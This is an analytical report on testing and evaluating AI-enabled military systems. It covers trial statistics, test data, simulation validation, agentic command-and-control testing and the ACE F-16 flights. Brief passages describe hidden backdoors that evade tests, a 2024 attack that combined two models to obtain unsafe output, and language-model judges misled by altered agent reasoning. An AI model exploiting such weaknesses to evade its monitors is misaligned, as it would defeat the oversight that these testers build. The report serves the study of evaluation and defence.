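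Combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that most failures need only a few factors to coincide, which has held up well in ordinary software. If a failure depends on five factors with three levels each, there are 243 possible combinations of those factors, and 20 tests can cover at most 20 of them. The method also works best when a fault appears every time its conditions occur. A learned component on a moving vehicle might fail only one time in ten under a given combination, so a single trial would usually miss the failure.

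The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists combinatorial testing among its methods and describes it as "pseudo-exhaustive". There is some evidence that it works for autonomy. NIST cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues on automated driving, in which tests covering every combination of three factors revealed all the types of fault that the researchers had listed. Random testing and computer searches for failures did not always reveal them all. The result is encouraging, but the researchers' list may have been incomplete.

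Researchers have also applied combinatorial testing inside AI models. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one tool that tries to activate every combination of neurons, which may need a lot of computing power for large models. Another tool assembles composite images so that every combination of labels appears. But *TestifAI* (2026) points out that such methods have aimed for diverse tests and coverage, and do not predict how interacting conditions affect the model's behaviour. A high coverage score therefore shows that the tests were varied, but not how the model behaves in untested combinations. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) claims only that ideas from combinatorial testing "can add confidence", which seems about right.

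### How many faultless trials are enough

Covering arrays are good for finding faults, but they include odd combinations by design, so the share of tests that fail doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in service. To estimate that rate, testers need trials drawn at random from the conditions they expect.

Suppose the system fails in a proportion p of encounters, and the trials are independent. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 - p, so the chance that n trials all go well is (1 - p)^n. To exclude a failure rate of p with confidence C, testers need enough trials that a system this bad would produce a faultless series no more than 1 - C of the time:

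(1 - p)^n ≤ 1 - C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) ≤ ln(1 - C). Because ln(1 - p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of trials is

n = ln(1 - C) / ln(1 - p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure rate to exclude | Faultless trials at 95% confidence | Faultless trials at 99% confidence | Time for the 95% series at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
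| 10% | 29 | 44 | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 300 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 8 years |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about half as many trials again, while excluding a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The requirement for the armed vehicle, one wrong selection in 1,000 encounters, is in the 0.1 per cent row, so testers would need 2,995 encounters without an error for 95 per cent confidence. Simulation is the obvious way to run that many, if it is realistic enough.

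If one failure occurs, excluding a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 473 trials instead of the 299 needed when there are none. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent allowed, it has about one chance in four of failing at least once in 299 trials. A programme manager who knows this has a reason to ask for a looser requirement or a shorter test.

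A low failure rate can still produce many failures in use. If 50 vehicles each have 100 encounters a day, a failure rate of 0.01 per cent produces an error every two days on average. Ten faultless demonstrations might convince an audience that the machine works, but they cannot exclude a failure rate of 25 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The guidebook states that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare. It gives this as one reason to continue testing after fielding, when crews may be the first to encounter some of these failures.

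### The wrong mix of conditions, and an enemy who chooses them

The failure rate in the formula is an average over the conditions that testers sampled. A vehicle that never fails in clear weather but fails half the time in fog would have an overall failure rate of 0.5 per cent on a test range where 1 per cent of encounters are foggy. It would have roughly one chance in five of completing 299 trials without a failure. If it did, testers would correctly report a failure rate below 1 per cent for that mix of conditions. On a coast where 40 per cent of encounters are foggy, the same vehicle would fail in 20 per cent of all encounters.

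Testers can reduce this problem by treating each condition separately, but this requires many trials. Ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate in each of 20 conditions takes 299 faultless trials per condition, or 5,980 in all. The trials must also be independent. Thirty runs past the same parked truck on one afternoon share the same dust and light, so they provide much less evidence than thirty runs in different places.

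Enemies pose a deeper problem because they choose conditions rather than drawing them at random. If the vehicle fails in just one of the 3.5 billion combinations, random trials will almost certainly miss it, and the average failure rate will be negligible. But an enemy who discovers that combination can try to recreate it in every encounter. The worst case that the enemy can find and reproduce then matters far more than the average.

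Forces have long faced jamming and camouflage, and testers have long included enemy threats in their tests. The department's 2024 manual extends this to AI by requiring live-fire testing to include evasion, in which an attacker deceives the AI into producing a wrong result, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train or test it. This requirement is useful, but testers still have to guess what the enemy will try.

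Porter and colleagues think that testing against a fixed list of threats is inadequate for systems that learn. They propose estimating how quickly an enemy can find a new way to exploit the system and comparing that with how quickly the system's owners can respond. This comparison is a better test than checking the system against last year's list, but it is much harder to turn into a contractual requirement.

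### The gaps between test points

The arithmetic so far has treated every trial as separate evidence. Engineers can usually learn more from each trial because they understand the physics. Flight testers, for example, fly an aircraft near the edges of its expected envelope rather than at every speed and height, and use aerodynamics to infer that it is safe between those points and likely to fail beyond them. Physical systems can also change abruptly, as when a wing stalls, but engineers know roughly which conditions to test for this.

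A learned component comes with no theory of which conditions affect its behaviour, so testers may vary light and distance without knowing whether it relies on either. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on roads where the edge usually comes with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or bank. The car may learn to look for the rise, and it would appear to detect road edges perfectly. At a cliff, it would find no rise and drive over. More tests on roads with kerbs would miss this flaw and increase confidence in the car.

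Testers often call such a failure a "discontinuity", meaning a sudden change in behaviour between test points. Porter and colleagues object to the term. They argue that the car behaved consistently and the testers were wrong about the rule it was following. On this view, the count of 3^20 combinations is too optimistic, because it assumes that the list of 20 factors includes the ones that affect the machine's behaviour.

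They conclude that testers should look for behaviour they failed to predict, including surprisingly good behaviour, as well as poor performance. This makes sense for the people who have to use the machine, though it may seem odd to a buyer who just wants it to work. A commander can keep a vehicle out of fog if its weakness in fog is predictable. But if a vehicle succeeds for reasons nobody understands, its supervisor can't tell when it will stop succeeding.

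As a remedy, the study proposes working out how the system makes its decisions and then testing that explanation. This is easiest when programmers wrote the rules or built the software in separate modules. Testers can feed artificial inputs to one module, check its output, and then test longer and longer chains of modules. With a single large neural network, testers have to infer what drives its decisions from its responses to many inputs, which takes a lot of realistic data. In 2020 the study called these techniques promising but demanding, and doubted that the department's workforce had enough expertise to use them widely.

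Learned components do not all deserve the same suspicion, and some autonomous devices have no learned components. A simple pressure mine selects its victims without an operator, and testers understand exactly what sets it off, so they can predict without a trial that it will not distinguish a soldier from a child. A sentry robot that fires at approaching enemies does a similar job, but testers cannot make such predictions until they know how it recognises an enemy.

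### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property, without relying on a sample of test cases. In model checking, a program examines every state that a finite model of the system can reach. Theorem proving can handle more complicated systems, and in it engineers use software to construct a proof that the design meets its specification. Engineers can also analyse code without running it, to find faults such as two processes each waiting forever for the other.

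For the armed vehicle, engineers might prove that the software can never send a firing command unless it has received a valid authorisation and the safety switch is off. Such a proof would cover every sequence of messages in the model, including those no tester would think of. No number of faultless trials could provide the same guarantee. A supervisor could then rely on the switch whatever the rest of the software was doing.

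But the proof applies only to the model and the specification. It assumes that the switch sends the right signal and that the processor works as described. It cannot show that the person in front of the camera is a combatant, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of "combatant" in terms of pixels. The robot arm's engineers would have the same difficulty with "object". Proofs that took less time and money would still have this limit, because the difficulty is in stating what to prove.

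Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak, who work at NIST, say in slides for a workshop at the US nuclear regulator that formal proofs work for some parts of autonomous systems but are limited. The Department of Defense similarly treats proofs as one kind of evidence to combine with tests, and advises engineers to document the assumptions behind the proofs. NIST's project page goes too far when it says that formal verification "cannot be applied" to systems such as self-driving cars.

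### How much of this is new

Autonomy worsens the old problems of vague requirements and incomplete test coverage. The zero-failure formula gives the same answer for a parachute as for a self-driving truck, but the truck has far more conditions to specify and test.

The loss of a reliable way to infer how a system will behave between test points is closer to a new problem. It comes from learned components rather than autonomy itself, so it also affects stationary decision aids that use them, while an autonomous vehicle with simple, readable rules may largely avoid it. Conventional testing was affordable mainly because this kind of inference let testers test only some conditions. The 2024 manual requires testers to define the full range of conditions in which a system will operate and to justify their conclusions across all of it. Physics can provide much of that justification for an aircraft,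 but testers have to build it themselves for a learned component, and the manual does not explain in any detail how.

The manual also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, or generative AI. The department intends to add both when its test procedures mature.

Test teams may not know that a system contains a learned component. Porter and colleagues report that the department's AI centre once asked weapons programmes to declare whether they involved AI. None replied that they did, although the centre's own count was several hundred. Budgets, politics or disagreement about what counts as AI may partly explain this. A team that does not know about a learned component is likely to space its test points as if physics could predict the system's behaviour between them.

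## Test data and the behaviour of learned components

To build a learned component such as a target recogniser, developers collect images that people have labelled "tank" or "not a tank", and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until most of its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like that testers could look up, so they find out what the recogniser does by showing it images and counting its mistakes. That count is only as informative as the test images, so it matters who chose them and whether the developers had already used them.

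### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on the operational testing of AI divides a model's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Origin | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and tune the settings that control the learning | The same population as the training data | Yes |
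| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model | Possibly the same population again | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model will perform in operations | Realistic scenarios, with no item from the other three sets | No |

Despite its name, a validation set does little to check that a system is right for its real use. If all the training and validation images come from one summer exercise in Germany, a good validation score shows only that the model performs well on images from that exercise. The independent set is supposed to test the model more broadly. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. They must also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs and add to the set over time.

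Developers are not allowed to see the independent test set because a model can memorise the images it is trained on. If they trained the model on the test images, even by accident, it could get them right without being able to recognise a tank it had not seen before.

Test scores can also leak information to developers. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a recogniser, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and score them all on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will typically be about 92.4 per cent, although the version that achieves it is no more accurate than the others. The manual keeps the images from developers, but it does not limit how often testers may reuse the set or tell developers the scores.

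The manual is also inconsistent about whether testers should share test data. One paragraph has developers and testers share the "test datasets", while another tells testers to withhold them (it presumably means the independent ones). The programme manager and the test organisations also set up a "trusted agent" who helps to develop and maintain the test data. This gives a manager who needs the system to pass some say in who looks after the data used to test it.

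A test result also applies only to the trained version of the model that was tested. Training is partly random, so developers who repeat it on the same data may get a different model. Engineers may then compress the model to fit the small computer on a drone, and the manual tells testers to consider how compression affects performance.

### Precision, recall and what an average can hide

Testers usually begin with a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's answers with the correct ones. In an invented example, they show a recogniser 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a tank.

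| | Recogniser reports a tank | Recogniser reports no tank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the image | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No tank in the image | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 940 out of 1,000, or 94 per cent. This sounds impressive, but a recogniser that never reported a tank would score 80 per cent. Precision is the share of reported tanks that are real, and recall is the share of real tanks that the model reports:

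precision = 180 / (180 + 40) = 82 per cent

recall = 180 / (180 + 20) = 90 per cent

An operator deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know the precision, while a commander estimating how many tanks remain undetected needs the recall. Engineers can usually trade one for the other by changing how confident the model must be before it raises an alert. A stricter setting might find only 150 of the tanks but raise just ten false alarms, which would lift precision to 94 per cent and cut recall to 75 per cent. The better setting depends on the mission. A navy clearing mines would rather investigate a few rocks than miss a mine, but a false alarm in a weapon that selects its own targets could kill someone.

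Precision also depends on how common tanks are. A fifth of the test images contained one, but on a real patrol it might be one image in 100. If the recogniser works as well as before, it will still find 90 per cent of the tanks and raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other images. In 10,000 images it will find 90 of the 100 tanks and raise 495 false alarms. Precision falls to 15 per cent, so about five alerts in six are wrong. An operator who had learned the test precision of 82 per cent would trust far too many alerts. A test report that gives precision should also give the false-alarm rate and the mix of images.

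The 90 per cent recall may hide a worse problem, that the recogniser misses most camouflaged tanks. Perhaps 180 of the 200 tanks stood in the open, where the recogniser found 176 (98 per cent), and 20 stood under camouflage nets, where it found only four (20 per cent). If an enemy put nets over 80 per cent of its tanks, overall recall would fall to about 36 per cent. The figure for nets is itself uncertain, because with only 20 images the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent.

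Testers can break down their results only by conditions that someone recorded. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the errors of many learned components do not follow a predictable statistical distribution. Performance may not decline smoothly towards the edge of the operating envelope, and unacceptable behaviour can occur at scattered points throughout it.

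The guidebook therefore expects testers to examine average and worst-case performance separately, perhaps with different methods. Design of experiments may be good enough for the average, although it tends to make learned components look more predictable than they are. To find the worst cases, testers have to use the result of each test to choose the next. The automated tools for this search need a simulation that officials have approved for the purpose. Testers may also be unable to repeat a failure, because a tiny difference in the input can change the output and they cannot recreate every pixel of a live scene.

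Even when testers find the conditions in which a learned component fails, they still have to explain them to the crew. Pilots can memorise a maximum speed, but not 300 scattered combinations of light, angle and background. The guidebook acknowledges that describing such conditions concisely to operators is a new challenge.

### How far the results apply in combat

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The drop in precision on patrol was one example. Shift can also come from a new camera, new terrain, or an enemy who starts mounting guns on civilian pickup trucks. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the study of the Air Force, cites Project Maven as an example of why developers have to retrain models when this happens.

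The Pentagon's manual requires unfamiliar examples in the independent set partly for this reason, and directs testers to support timely detection of changes in the data after fielding. Both measures help, but testers cannot sample every unfamiliar condition. A recogniser that was trained on pictures of German summers and copes with pictures of desert may still fail in snow. Testers can report how well it performed in the conditions they sampled, and should state that its performance in other conditions is unknown.

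A model can also rely on a shortcut feature, which is something that appeared with the target in the training data but is not part of it. The car relied on a shortcut feature when it drove over a cliff because it had learned to look for kerbs. If most training photographs of enemy tanks came from drones and most of friendly tanks came from the ground, a recogniser might learn only to tell the camera angles apart, and it would still score very well on a test set from the same population.

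Testers could then claim only that the model can separate those two collections of photographs. To claim that it recognises enemy tanks, they need to test it on images that break the link, such as enemy tanks photographed from the ground. Techniques for explaining a model's decisions can also sometimes expose a shortcut. But testers are unlikely to collect images that break a link they have not thought of, so passing these tests doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

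Adversarial inputs are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model fail, such as a painted pattern that stops a recogniser from detecting a truck. The National Academies found that published research on attacks often assumed the attacker had unimpeded access to the model, which the normal protections of Air Force systems would make unlikely. This finding is less reassuring for a model inside a small drone, because an enemy can shoot the drone down and take it apart.

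More worryingly, the committee also found that defences trained against known attacks did not work against novel ones, and that models that resisted attack better often performed worse. Some attackers plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the best available tests might not detect before a particular trigger sets it off. Testers who have attacked a recogniser for two weeks without success cannot report that it is secure, only which methods they tried.

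Some enemy behaviour is missing from the data because armed forces conceal certain radar modes, decoys and tactics in peacetime so that opponents cannot prepare for them. This problem is much older than AI, and testers of conventional radar receivers have always had to rely on intelligence about the concealed behaviour. Learned components add a difficulty, because a classifier with a fixed list of labels will give an unfamiliar radar one of those labels unless its designers have included an "unknown" option.

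An independent test set built from defence planning scenarios measures performance against the enemy that planners expect, so the result depends on the intelligence being right. It would help operators if test reports showed which threats testers copied from recordings or captured equipment and which they had to guess.

Test scores are also harder to interpret when the training data are proprietary. The Department of Defense's manual requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations should also help to shape contracts so that they can obtain the trained model and details of how the contractor trained it. If a contractor withholds this information, testers cannot confirm that the independent set shares no data with the training set. Nor can they measure how different the two sets are, which the manual suggests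 as one way to judge whether a test was adequate. They can still report the score, but they can't tell whether the model recognised the objects in the test images or had memorised those images during training.

### Air Force testing in 2023 and the guidance since

The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and that each project improvised. Most of the projects the committee reviewed followed sound commercial practice, but improvised methods are inconsistent and hard to scale. The work had concentrated on models that interpret images and language, and had not yet fully addressed testing whole systems.

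Nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had the authority to change this throughout the department. The committee welcomed the Air Force's naming of a chief of AI test and operations in 2022 but judged that the post lacked the necessary powers. It concluded that the Air Force could not successfully incorporate AI at the time. It recommended that a general or senior civilian take charge of AI testing and that independent teams attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

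Some of this is now out of date. The committee complained that the operational test office had not published formal Pentagon-wide guidance on AI, but the office did so in its December 2024 manual. The two developmental testing guidebooks, on AI-enabled systems and on autonomous systems, followed in 2025. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists courses on AI test policy and on planning tests of AI-enabled systems.

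The committee also asked for a skilled workforce. Progress there is harder to see, given the cuts to the operational test office and the vacancies Oliverio reported in the responsible AI division. The new manual addresses the complaint about missing guidance, but it is not evidence that any particular Air Force test has improved.

### Systems that the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It still excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as late as July 2026 and shows no change to this manual, although the department issued a new one on cyber testing in February 2026.

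The exclusion makes technical sense because a confusion matrix needs a correct answer for each input. In reinforcement learning, a model makes a series of choices, and developers can often judge those choices only at the end, by whether the model reached its goal. Generative AI can give many acceptable answers to one question, and people often use it for tasks its developers never trained it to do. Testers therefore have to find out which tasks it is reliable for, as well as how well it does a given task. In February 2025 the Department of Defense's guidebook called the testing of generative AI "still in its infancy" and said later editions would cover it.

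The exclusion affects weapons as well as chatbots because, according to the same guidebook, engineers use reinforcement learning in automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare. The manual is not quite consistent, since its instructions to testers include planning for "hallucinations", a problem mostly associated with generative AI.

The department has fielded a lot of generative AI. At the end of August 2026, it added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The OpenAI product went through months of security testing before officials approved it for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Such testing is necessary, but an officer can't learn from it how often the product's summaries are wrong.

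The portal also supports agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out a series of steps. DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China* reports that more than 100,000 have been deployed through the portal. Many may do office work and need much lighter testing than a weapon.

Agent Network, which the Department of War launched in June 2026, is a more serious case. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The announcement states that the agents do not select or strike targets themselves. But they determine what the commander sees, so recall matters here too. If they miss an important development, the options may look complete without it.

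The Jerusalem Post reports that a January 2026 memorandum by Hegseth mentioned partly or fully automated campaign planning and "kill-chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" of Agent Network. The manual excludes generative AI, but this does not exempt it from testing, because general rules on operational testing may still apply. However, testers lack the detailed procedures they have for a target recogniser, and the department did not explain in the announcement what they will use instead.

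### A proposal for testing agents

For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and argue that AI agents weaken all of them. Testers assume, for example, that they can specify a system's inputs in advance, that repeated trials are independent, and that the performance of separate parts is a good guide to the performance of the whole system.

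A single result from a recogniser is a label, while a single result from an agent is the whole trajectory of searches, messages and decisions that leads to its final answer. If an agent took 20 independent steps and got each one right 98 per cent of the time, only about two-thirds of its runs would be free of errors. In practice the steps are not independent, because each one affects the next. An agent can also reach a reasonable answer by an unsafe route, which testers will miss if they grade only the answer.

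In one of the paper's examples, an agent suggests moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also suggests moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers who sort behaviour into categories might file both suggestions under "reassign a unit" and examine only one. If they examined the maintenance suggestion, they would miss a proposal that leaves the attacking force exposed.

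Agents also choose their own data sources. If testers change the weather in a scenario, an agent may consult different databases, and testers cannot easily tell whether the weather or the databases changed the outcome.

Richard and colleagues recommend replacing broad claims, such as that an agent is safe for planning, with ten narrower ones. Testers would define the agent's role and the conditions in which commanders may rely on it. They would examine the steps the agent takes as well as its answers, and run the same task many times to learn how much the results vary. Software would check the most consequential actions against fixed rules before the agent could carry them out. Because an agent's memory can change its behaviour in service, testers would specify when the evidence stops being valid. A named authority would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

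Agents that work together would need to be tested together. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models. With either model alone, the attacker succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a good reason not to approve the agents in a team one at a time.

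Some of the proposals will be hard to carry out. The idea of defining a system's role and conditions comes partly from automated driving, where engineers can list types of road and weather, but an enemy will not keep to such a list. Another proposal is to have a language model grade the trajectories, since people could not read them all. But rewording the grading instructions can change the verdict even when their meaning stays the same. In one study the paper cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues sensibly suggest using such judges to sort cases for closer attention rather than to certify a system.

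They did not try the scheme on a working command system. They inferred the weaknesses of current tests from how agents and test methods work, and many of the remedies are untested in command and control. Classified programmes may be further ahead. The case for narrower claims is still strong, because it rests mostly on the logic of testing and because an army could adopt such claims before the better tools arrive.

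The paper identifies human supervision as a problem but leaves most of it for later research. Test teams will struggle to measure supervision. In one of the paper's examples, officers approve nearly all of an agent's recommendations, which could mean that the agent is very reliable or that the officers have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues suggest recording when officers reject a recommendation and why.

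## Simulation and its differences from live tests

Testers who need thousands of trials to measure a rare failure can seldom run them all live, so they run most in simulation. Shield AI, a US company that builds AI pilots, reports in its case study *Autonomy for the World* that its agents complete millions of simulated dogfights a day. In the main US programme to put such agents in a real fighter, the aircraft made 21 test flights in about ten months.

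Simulation is also safer than live testing, and an enemy can't observe it from a ship offshore. The operational test office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible".

A reinforcement learning agent needs an enormous amount of practice, and data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out. Developers therefore train the agent in a simulator, and testers may then test it in the same one. If the simulated aircraft turns more tightly than the real one, the agent will learn tactics that rely on those turns, and the tactics will work in the simulated test even though they may fail in a real aircraft.

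The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends simulators that the government owns and keeps separate from the developer's goals. It describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and warns that relying on it too much may lead to surprises in real use. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so simulations that run faster give less realistic results.

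### How officials approve a simulation

Before testers use a simulation as evidence, officials must accredit it, which means accepting it for a stated purpose. A flight simulator might show well enough how an aircraft turns but not whether its radar can tell a decoy from a missile. Under the operational test office's older guidance, the service's test agency sets the criteria for accepting a model and makes its own assessment. The office must agree to the agency's accreditation plan before the work starts.

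The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the current rules. It replaced memoranda from 2002 and 2016, so the need to validate simulations was recognized well before AI flew a fighter aircraft.

Validation depends on comparing simulated results with live ones, and the guidebook tells analysts to compare the spread as well as the average. Suppose a simulated truck and a real one both detect pedestrians at 400 metres on average, but the standard deviation is 20 metres for the simulated truck and 80 metres for the real one. If the truck needs 300 metres' warning and both sets of results follow a normal distribution, the simulated truck will detect pedestrians too late about once in 3.5 million encounters, and the real truck more than once in ten.

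A handful of live trials may be too few to establish how often the real truck is late. If the figure of 80 metres came from ten live runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 146 metres, and the truck might be late in anywhere from 3 to 25 per cent of encounters.

### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Testers often mix real and simulated elements in one event. Live testing uses real equipment in a real place. In virtual testing, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In constructive testing, the computer simulates the people as well. The guidebook advises programmes to begin with mostly constructive tests and to add virtual and live elements as the system matures. A mixed test might fly a real jet against a simulated missile, which puts real strain on the airframe without firing a real missile at it.

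Testers can also try the software on a surrogate, a stand-in for the aircraft that will eventually carry it. The guidebook describes a progression from simulated physics to a cheap drone, then to a modified fighter, and finally to the operational aircraft. Crashing a drone costs little, but a small aircraft may have less computing power than the final one, and testers may miss problems that arise only when the parts of the full system work together.

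### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in August 2020 AI agents fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot flying in a simulator. The winning agent won all five matches against the pilot, according to The Washington Times (2024).

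Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rules to stop the AI from overloading the aircraft's structure, and that engineers added these only before the live flights. The AI had beaten a human under the simulator's rules, but some of its manoeuvres might have damaged a real jet.

For the live flights, DARPA used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA had planned to fly a smaller aircraft first, but says skipping that step saved a year or more. AI agents flew the X-62A 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Some agents came from DARPA's programme and others from an Air Force programme on longer-range combat. All their opponents were simulated.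 DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it did not describe.

The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. The AI flew defensively at first, then offensively, and finally nose to nose with its opponent, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. According to the Department of Defense, those flights took place from December 2022 to September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

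The 21 flights tested many versions of AI agents from four teams, and the crews switched between agents. In a single four-week period, engineers changed more than 30,000 lines of code and adjusted up to 8 million parameters in each agent's neural network, Shield AI said in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024). Each flight included many test points, so the teams gathered more evidence than they would have from 21 single tests, but that evidence was spread across the different versions.

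### The safety pilots and the corrections

Sources disagree about how the AI behaved in flight. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the AI stopped performing as it had in simulation, and that many of the novel behaviours that had excited its developers became "reasons that the test pilots would shut off the autonomy". But Kohler states that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager told the magazine that the pilots never had to take control during the earlier flights either.

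Wallin was describing other people's tests and did not say which flights were involved. Both accounts could be true if pilots ended some tests early but did not regard this as being forced to take over.

The X-62A also has an automatic safeguard that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because at first things still seem to be going wrong. A trip could therefore have taken control from the AI even on a flight when nobody touched the switch. The official accounts don't give the number of trips, which would be more informative than the pilots' record of not using the switch.

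Shield AI gives the clearest example of a correction. Test pilots noticed that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the AI's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no figures.

Engineers often changed the software overnight and loaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already flying, according to Aerospace America. They also fed flight data back into the simulator for further training (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*). Agents that had learned in the simulator went on to fly a real jet in close combat, so Gray's comment to Copp that until you fly, "it's all guesswork" understates the simulator's value.

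DARPA's programme manager declined to say who won the live dogfights because the results are secret. Copp reported in May 2024 that some versions were already beating human pilots, but without scores, outsiders cannot compare the live results with the five straight wins in 2020.

*Safe and Effective* (Wallin, CNAS, 2025) warns that novel tactics may improve a machine's performance but put off the testers and operators who have to accept it. It recommends placing operators with developers early, requiring contractors to disclose which parts of a system use AI, and adapting test safety rules to the lower risk to life when nobody is on board. Such rules could save time and improve the evidence, because a safety pilot who stops a strange manoeuvre prevents testers from learning whether it would have worked.

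### What later flights have added

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Air Force's test pilot school worked with Lockheed Martin on AI agents that evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within the range. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen live flights.

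The agents mostly flew as expected, but one began a left turn by banking right and pushing the nose down, so the crew floated out of their seats. The participants concluded that their method had successfully transferred the agents from simulation to flight. That seems fair for the flying itself, but the missiles were simulated, so the flights could not show whether an agent would escape a real one.

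*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a controller to steer an aircraft into a target. Early flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the system that located the target was at fault. They switched to a virtual target, which removed the locating system from the test, and the controller then flew much as it had in simulation.

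They also found mismatches between simulation and flight that are easy to overlook. The controller had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but earlier flights had supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second. In simulation, the engagement ended at interception, but the real aircraft flew on through the virtual target and sometimes turned violently to find it again.

DARPA (2026) announced in July 2026 that AI agents had flown a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit. The agency's next programme covers combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. The outcome of such combat depends less on how tightly a jet turns and more on sensors, missiles and the enemy's countermeasures, which are much harder to simulate with confidence.

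### Validating what nobody can test live

Engineers can check a simulated F-16 against decades of real flights. They have far less data for checking a simulation of an enemy's newest missile, which they may never have seen fired. But they need simulation most for the missile, because they cannot arrange a live test, and without that test they also lack the data to verify the simulation. Accreditation cannot solve this problem, so officials can only decide how much unverified modelling they will accept.

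Like concealed radar modes, differences between simulation and live tests were a problem before AI, but autonomy makes the problem worse because a system's decisions can depend on small details of the simulation. An engineer who wrote a missile's guidance rule can work out how much an error in the simulation would matter, whereas a learned agent's tactics may depend on the error without anyone knowing.

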